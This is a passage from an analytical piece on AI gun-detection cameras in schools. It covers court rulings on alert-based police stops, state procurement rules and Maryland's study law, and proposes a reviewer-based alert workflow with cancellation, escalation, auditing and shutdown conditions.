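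Courts have ruled on police stops that followed automated alerts from ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the stop of a car leaving the street where the system had reported shots. Emergency callers had also reported gunfire, and the court doubted that a single ShotSpotter alert would have been enough. In *State v. Nimmer* (2022), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the stop of a man who was the only person officers found when they arrived within about a minute, and who sped up and turned one side of his body away from them. In both cases, the alert gave police a location, and they had other reasons to suspect the person they stopped.

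That reasoning applies only partly to camera-based gun detection. ShotSpotter reports a place, while a camera alert singles out a person, so an officer may be less inclined to look for other evidence. The judge in Osorio's face-match lawsuit also wanted corroboration before an arrest.

Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), police may act on a colleague's report if the colleague who issued it had reasonable suspicion. Forwarding a weak alert through a principal, a school officer and a dispatcher therefore doesn't make it legally stronger, even if it sounds more certain at each step.

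The remedies for breaking the rule are weaker than the rule itself. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers arrested a man on a warrant that had been withdrawn months earlier but not removed from the database. The Supreme Court still let prosecutors use the drugs and gun the officers found on him, because the mistake was isolated negligence. Excluding evidence doesn't help a student who had only a bag of crisps, since he had nothing illegal to exclude. He has to sue for damages, as the Kenwood students have done, and courts judge officers by what they knew at the time. An officer who never heard about a cancellation may be easier to defend than one who did, which gives police departments little legal incentive to pass cancellations on.

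### State purchasing laws

States can influence what happens to an unconfirmed alert through the products they pay for. Jacobs reports that lawmakers in several states where ZeroEyes has registered lobbyists have passed purchasing rules that effectively make it the only approved vendor. In Kansas, a 2024 budget proposal offered grants for gun-detection software under criteria that only ZeroEyes met, according to the Associated Press. The software had to be patented, have a federal anti-terrorism designation and already be in use in at least 30 states, among other conditions.

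Some of these criteria have a reasonable purpose, since a state may not want to pay for an untried product. But the number of states using a product measures sales, and a patent doesn't show how often the software is wrong. A state that wanted fewer false police calls could instead require an independent test of the false-positive rate.

The choice of vendor can also determine who reviews the alerts. A rule that favours ZeroEyes also favours a system in which the school normally can't cancel an alert before the police receive it. A state could leave the choice of vendor open and require a local check before any armed dispatch.

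Other American limits on these systems are narrower. New York's school ban and the Rite Aid settlement concern facial recognition, and the federal order against Evolv concerns the company's advertising claims.

### Maryland's study

Maryland passed a law on AI weapon detection five months before the Kenwood stop, but it only ordered a study. The Maryland General Assembly's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) requires the Maryland Center for School Safety to study how best to detect weapons and report them "rapidly" to the police. The center must ask for any available assessments of the technology's efficacy, bias and privacy, among other things. The law doesn't require new tests or require anyone to verify an alert.

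*Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), an interim report by the Maryland Center for School Safety, concludes that every alert needs a human check because no system is fully accurate. Yet some vendors sell human monitoring as an optional extra. Four of Maryland's 24 school systems were using AI video analytics in October 2025 and six more were considering it, so several districts may soon have to decide whether to pay for that check or do it themselves.

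Districts could easily make this choice based on cost. They reported paying about $3,000 per school to set up camera software, plus $100 to $300 per camera each year, with an extra charge for monitoring. They also named staffing as a main obstacle to weapon detection generally. A district that saves money by declining the vendor's reviewers will need its own staff to watch the screen whenever the system is on, including after school hours.

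The Maryland Center for School Safety also describes sending each alert to several people "for redundancy". This makes an alert less likely to go unanswered, but it gives more people a chance to act on one that has been cancelled, as happened at Kenwood. Maryland needs rules on how many people should review an alert and which of them may call the police.

The final report, with recommendations, is due by 1 December 2026. The law behind the study expires on 30 June 2027, so making verification compulsory would require a new law.

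## Designing a system that waits for human review

The Maryland Center for School Safety wants a person to check every alert, but police can still respond to an alert that a reviewer has rejected, as they did at Kenwood. A vendor or district that promises only "a human in the loop" has not said what happens when that person is away, loses the connection or disagrees with a colleague. A district can decide this in advance by listing every state an alert can be in and what may happen in each.

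The table does this for gun alerts from school cameras. It applies to systems where the vendor's analyst looks first and forwards anything that resembles a gun to a district reviewer, who then decides. No district appears to have tested these rules as a whole.

| State of the alert | What may happen | What may not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | The reviewer gets the live camera view, and one member of staff on site gets a request to check a monitor | Lockdown or armed dispatch |
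| Confirmed | The named reviewer orders a lockdown, armed dispatch or both | Any intervention the reviewer didn't order |
| Cancelled | The word "Cancelled" replaces the picture on every device, and the dispatcher gets a notice | Forwarding, or any intervention based on the alert |
| Reviewer unreachable | The alert goes to a backup after 15 seconds, then to the next person | Armed dispatch, or a lockdown except as a last resort during lessons |
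| Connection lost | Devices show "status unknown", and staff use the telephone | Acting on the last status a device received |
| Reviewers disagree | The one who confirmed may order a lockdown while a supervisor decides about the police | Armed dispatch before the supervisor decides |

An unreviewed alert is almost certainly false, so the system automatically takes only steps that do little harm in a false alarm. It does not start a lockdown or call the police until someone has seen the picture.

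Only a named reviewer can confirm an alert, so that nobody mistakes a vendor's "verified" label for a decision that there is a threat. The reviewer orders each intervention separately because alerts involving real guns can require different responses. For example, a hunting rifle on the back seat of a parked car may require an officer but not a lockdown.

The system should treat a lost connection separately from a pending review, because the reviewer may already have answered. If the reviewer cancels an alert but the cancellation doesn't reach a principal's phone, the phone will keep showing a suspected gun. Each device should check in with the server every few seconds and hide the picture if it gets no reply.

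A disagreement between reviewers is more worrying if they often miss real guns. In the invented school, about 16 per cent of the alerts that the vendor's analyst passes are real. If two equally accurate district reviewers independently judge one of these alerts and disagree, the chance that it is real falls to about 7 per cent. But if each reviewer wrongly cancels 30 per cent of real guns, as people did with rare targets in laboratory searches, a disagreement raises the chance to about 45 per cent. A district that hasn't measured its reviewers' accuracy can't tell which figure is closer, so the system shouldn't automatically follow either reviewer. If the supervisor doesn't decide within 30 seconds, the alert should move to the next person entitled to decide.

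### Grading the response

The alarm industry already has a five-level scale for this in the Monitoring Association's *Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS) Standard* (2024), a draft revision of a standard for burglar alarms. At level 0, the monitoring centre doesn't call the police. At level 1, it calls them with no further information. Level 2 means somebody is probably on the premises, level 3 adds an apparent threat to property, and level 4 an apparent threat to life.

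Under one AVS rule, a customer's special instructions can't raise an alarm's level on their own, which would help schools directly. ZeroEyes says school officials ask it to forward doubtful images, which may be how the image of a clarinet in Oviedo reached the police. Under the AVS rule, its analysts could still have forwarded the image, but not as a more serious alert than it justified.

Other parts of the standard suit gun detection less well. Level 1 is the default and still leads to a police call, so the standard is fail-open for an alarm nobody can confirm or cancel. The standard also lets software alone establish a threat to life, for example by detecting someone presenting a weapon in a threatening way. That makes the alarm level 4, which goes to the police without a call to the site first. SDM, a security trade magazine, describes a more cautious practice in which the software only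 proposes level 4 and the operator makes the final assessment. A school should require this practice in its contract.

Cameras can do some of the low-harm checking. Police1's *Cameras, connections and real-time data* reports that Houston's high schools use overhead cameras to verify alarms from walk-through weapon detectors. Checking a screen does not delay or embarrass pupils, whereas a bag search takes time and embarrasses some of them.

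### Making a cancellation binding

Matthews reports that Omnilert's notifications can include an alert's status, but Kenwood's principal was looking at an enlarged picture and missed the cancellation. Phones should receive a link to the picture instead of the picture itself. The server can then replace the image with "Cancelled" in letters that fill the screen at any zoom level.

The app should also block forwarding and screenshots. Someone could still photograph the screen with another phone, so every picture needs the alert number, the time and "unreviewed, do not forward" printed across it. If the Kenwood screenshot had included an alert number, the school resource officer or the police could have looked up the alert's status.

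The dispatcher needs to know about a cancellation even if the district never requested officers. The Monitoring Association requires a centre that has called the police to contact them again and try to cancel the response if it learns there is no emergency. That rule wouldn't have helped at Kenwood, because the reviewers hadn't called the police. A district could send the dispatch centre a one-line notice of every cancellation, without the picture. The notice would appear on screen only when somebody reported a weapon at the same address. The dispatcher at 7:21 p.m. would have seen that reviewers had cancelled an alert at Kenwood a quarter of an hour earlier, and could have asked whether anyone had seen a gun.

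Canceling an alert must never block an emergency call. A teacher who sees a gun should dial 911 whatever the app shows, and the dispatcher should treat her report as new evidence. A principal who thinks the reviewers have misread the image needs a button that reopens the alert and connects her to them, because without one she is likely to bypass them.

### Fewer recipients and one channel

An unreviewed alert should go only to the analyst, the reviewer or backup, and one staff member on site, because each has a role in handling it. Principals and police officers can receive the alert once it is confirmed. At Kenwood, most recipients had no part in reviewing the image.

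Schools should also contact police by a single route. In an after-action report on another school emergency, the Maryland Center for School Safety found that staff bypassed the 911 system by notifying the school resource officer directly, which left the first dispatch incomplete. At Kenwood, the school resource officer similarly called the local precinct because it was after school hours, according to Baltimore County Public Schools. An officer stationed at the school may be the nearest help and should get confirmed alerts at once, but requests for more police should still go through the dispatcher.

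Agencies can share a single channel while using different products. Maryland officials who met to discuss emergency communications unanimously opposed a statewide panic-button mandate and recommended better links between dispatch centres' computers, according to a study by the Maryland Center for School Safety. Without those links, a notice to county dispatchers may never reach a town police force that uses its own system.

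Officers on their way need the picture and a clear account of what is still unconfirmed, because that uncertainty is easily lost. For example, the AVS standard defines a level 4 call as one with an apparent threat to life, but The Monitoring Association's *TMA-AVS-01 Standard for Public Safety*, a summary for emergency call centres, describes it as a "confirmed threat to life". A dispatcher who relies on the summary will think the caller is more certain than the standard requires.

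In the standard's sample script, the operator expresses uncertainty by saying that the person "appears to have a firearm". A school's version might be: "One reviewer thinks a boy by the picnic tables is holding a handgun. Nobody at the school has seen it. He is sitting with three friends." The dispatcher should read this over the radio, because an officer who is driving can't study a phone, and a supervisor should look at the picture before the officers get out of their cars.

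According to Simpson, the complaint describes eight officers and at least six police cars at Kenwood. After the officers found no weapons, one of them said, "It's the Omnilert." If the radio call had identified Omnilert as the source, officers who knew about the system's false alarms might have approached more cautiously.

### When the reviewer doesn't answer

The students' lawyer says there are 12 false positives a day in Baltimore County, or about 4,400 a year. If the first reviewer failed to answer one in ten, a rate invented for this example, about 440 a year would go unanswered. A backup reviewer with the same rate would reduce that to about 44, and a third reviewer to about four.

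This calculation is valid only if the three people are absent for unrelated reasons. A power cut or a public holiday could make all three unavailable, so the backup should work in a different building with a different internet connection.

A backup reviewer is the best remedy because they supply the missing judgement with a delay of a few seconds. Timed escalation sends them the alert if nobody acknowledges it within 15 seconds, the same limit as in the fire alarm sequence. But if the last step is an automatic request for officers, armed police are called when time runs out, without anyone having decided to send them.

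The last step can instead be to send the picture to a dispatcher for review. Dispatch centres have staff at all hours. Dispatchers know less about schools and may be busy with real emergencies, but at these rates they would get only about 44 pictures a year across the county.

If the dispatcher doesn't answer either, the remaining option is to lock the school down automatically without sending armed responders. With the invented figures for a school of 1,000 pupils, this would save about one life for every 96,000 pupils who went through a false lockdown, a much better ratio than skipping an available reviewer would give.

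An automatic lockdown may still bring armed police, because frightened pupils text their parents and somebody calls 911 to report a gunman. The system would have to tell the dispatcher at once that the lockdown was automatic and that nobody had confirmed a weapon.

An automatic lockdown is also the wrong response to an alert like Kenwood's. Locked doors would have kept the four boys outside, and if one of them had really had a gun, the other three would have had nowhere to go. A school board could reasonably allow an automatic lockdown during lessons, after the reviewer, the backup and the dispatcher have all failed to answer. At other times the alert should keep ringing until somebody answers, and armed dispatch should always wait for a person.

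### An evening alert, second by second

In this invented example, pupils are waiting outside a school for their lifts home. The first reviewer's laptop has gone to sleep.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software flags an object in a boy's hand |
| 5 | The vendor's analyst forwards the alert to the first reviewer, and a coach gets a request to look at the office monitor |
| 20 | The first reviewer hasn't acknowledged the alert, so it goes to the backup |
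| 27 | The backup acknowledges it and watches the ten seconds of video before the alert |
| 40 | She opens a second camera and sees the boy lift the object to his mouth |
| 45 | She cancels the alert, and "Cancelled" replaces the picture on every device |
| 46 | The dispatch centre receives the cancellation notice |

If the backup had seen a gun at second 40, she could have confirmed the alert and sent for the police then. The sleeping laptop caused a 15-second delay. Regular check-ins from reviewers' computers would have prevented even that, because the system would have detected that the first reviewer was offline and sent the alert straight to the backup.

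If the backup hadn't acknowledged the alert by second 35, the dispatcher would have received the picture. Someone who acknowledges an alert may be interrupted before deciding, for example by a crying child, so the backup has 30 seconds from her acknowledgement, until second 57, to decide before the alert moves on.

A principal who opened the message 13 minutes later, as happened at Kenwood, would find no picture to enlarge or send. If she still had doubts, she could reopen the alert and speak to the backup, who had watched the boy eat.

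### Before launch

A district should begin with a silent trial, in which the software runs on the real cameras but only evaluators see its alerts. Hempfield rejected its Wi-Fi detector before staff had to rely on it. Such trials can still do harm. According to TechSpot, Hempfield's system kept collecting training data on pupils after they had entered the building, so the contract should limit what the vendor may collect and keep.

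The trial should cover several kinds of building and last long enough to include dark evenings and events such as a school play. Tampa Bay 28 reports that in Pinellas County, queues and false alarms were especially bad at one of the two pilot schools. If the district had tested the scanners only at the other school, they would have seemed much better.

Staff can set the threshold using local footage. They record it by walking past each camera with replica guns, then with umbrellas, instruments and phones, when the building is empty and the police know about the exercise. Even if a camera detects the replica on 30 walks out of 30, it could plausibly miss nearly 10 per cent of guns. One sensible choice is the lowest threshold at which reviewers can answer every alert in time during the busiest hour.

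The people in the chain also need practice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *K-12 School Security Guide Companion Product for School-Based Law Enforcement* (2024) recommends staff training, drills and tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an emergency without acting it out. A tabletop exercise for gun alerts should include a reviewer, a principal, a school resource officer and a dispatcher, but pupils needn't take part. The participants should rehearse what to do when the reviewer doesn't answer and when a cancellation arrives late.

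Testers should then try the equipment, for example by disconnecting the first reviewer and timing the backup, or by canceling a test alert and checking every recipient's phone. A test like that might have exposed the problem at Kenwood.

People forget training, so the alert screen should also show short instructions. The Maryland Center for School Safety found that staff at the site where parents collected their children worked more efficiently after watching an instructional video on arrival. Staff who receive a gun alert have no time for a video, but they can read "Don't call the police yet. A reviewer is checking this."

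### After launch

The Monitoring Association requires centres to keep alarm records for at least 12 months, with enough detail to show why an operator raised or lowered an alarm's level. If software analysed the video, the record must include the software's version number. At least every 90 days, centres must check a random sample of alarms, normally a tenth of them, and take corrective action if fewer than 80 per cent meet the standard.

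Schools need stricter rules for keeping records. The Kenwood students sued almost 13 months after the stop, and a centre that kept records for only the minimum period could have deleted the evidence by then. Districts should keep the full record of any alert that led to an intervention for as long as somebody could sue over it. They can delete pictures from cancelled alerts much sooner, which protects the privacy of pupils who did nothing wrong.

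Random samples are also poor at finding gun alerts that reviewers wrongly cancelled. At 12 alerts a day, a 10% sample from a 90-day period would contain 108 alerts. If the proportion were similar to Baltimore County's, about one of them would be serious enough for the police. A centre could therefore pass every audit without showing that its reviewers can recognise a gun. Test alerts mixed in with real ones measure this directly, provided the system marks them so that none can reach the police, even if no reviewer responds.

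Every month, the district should publish how many alerts reviewers confirmed, cancelled and left unanswered, how many led to police calls and stops, and how many involved a real gun. It can't count every gun the system missed, but it can report the guns that staff found by other means, say whether a camera should have detected them, and give the results of the seeded tests.

The conditions for switching off the system need to be written down before launch, when nobody has a decision to defend. The limits in the table are judgements that a district could reasonably change.

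| What happens | What the district switches off |
|---|---|
| Police act on a cancelled alert | All police notifications, until somebody has found and fixed the cause |
| No reviewer or backup is on duty | All interventions based on alerts |
| More than 1 per cent of alerts in a month get no answer | Police notifications, until there are enough reviewers |
| Reviewers wrongly cancel more than 5 per cent of seeded guns | Reliance on those reviewers, until they have retrained and passed a new test |
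| The vendor changes the software, or staff move a camera | Alerts from the affected cameras, until they pass a new silent trial |

Baltimore County still uses Omnilert in all its schools, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). That may be the right decision, but the district appears to have published no conditions under which it would stop using it.

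### Delay, liability and cost

The design adds some delay, but a clear procedure can save time. At Kenwood, the improvised route through the principal took 17 minutes to get police dispatched. If the gun had been real and the reviewers away, a backup who had to answer within seconds would have brought the police much sooner.

Officials may reasonably worry more about ignoring a real alert than about acting on a false one, because the detector records every unanswered warning and lawyers for a victim's family will ask for those records. But forwarding every alert doesn't remove the legal risk, since the Kenwood lawsuit is over a false alert. A log of who reviewed each alert, when, and why they cancelled it should help defend an honest mistake. If nobody reviews alerts at night, the district should say so publicly so that parents don't assume somebody is watching.

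Staffing is the hardest objection for a small district. Keeping one desk open at all times takes 168 hours a week, or about five people once leave is included. At an assumed $80,000 each, they would cost $400,000 a year. According to the Baltimore Sun's *Baltimore County Schools adds $2.66M technology purporting to detect guns using AI* (2023), Baltimore County approved a contract worth $2.66 million from August 2023 to May 2027, or about $700,000 a year. One desk would therefore add more than half to the annual bill, and two would cost more than the technology.

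Reviewing twelve alerts a day at 30 seconds each takes six minutes, so reviewers can do other jobs as long as they can drop them immediately. Several districts could also share a review desk, but its reviewers would know each school less well and would need a calendar of plays, dress-up days and band practice. CISA's *K-12 School Security Guide Companion Product for School Business Officials* (2024) gives business officials a role in overseeing the staff who run a security system, so they should see the cost of reviewers before they sign the contract.

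### The case for not installing it

Some people think schools shouldn't install these systems at all. Nearly all the alerts are false, no study has shown that the software prevents shootings, and every safeguard depends on people who may go years without seeing a real gun. The cameras also search every pupil all day. If a district never installs the software, a boy can't be made to kneel because of a cancelled alert.

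Baltimore County's contract costs about $16,000 for each of its 165 schools, money that could be spent in other ways. The officials who rejected a panic-button mandate in Maryland wanted the state to invest in reliable intercoms and better radio and mobile coverage inside schools. Both would help in a fire or a medical emergency as well as a shooting, without putting anyone under suspicion.

But detection systems have found real guns, including six in one district. Not all critics ask for a permanent ban. The Kenwood students' lawsuit asks for a pause, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law is helping to represent them, according to WMAR-2 News.

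The case against installing the system is convincing for a district that can't provide a reviewer and a backup whenever it is on. Security Today (2026), a trade magazine with no obvious reason to discourage sales, argues that schools should never treat video analytics as a standalone solution. Without reviewers, the district must either send unchecked alerts to the police or pay for alerts that nobody reads.

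The decision is closer for a district that can staff a review desk. A silent trial will show how many false alerts to expect and which staged guns the cameras miss, but not whether the system would ever save a life. The district could start by using alerts only to ask someone to look, without notifying the police. A staff member who then saw a gun would call 911, as she would without the software. The district would learn how useful the alerts were before any of them could trigger an armed police response.
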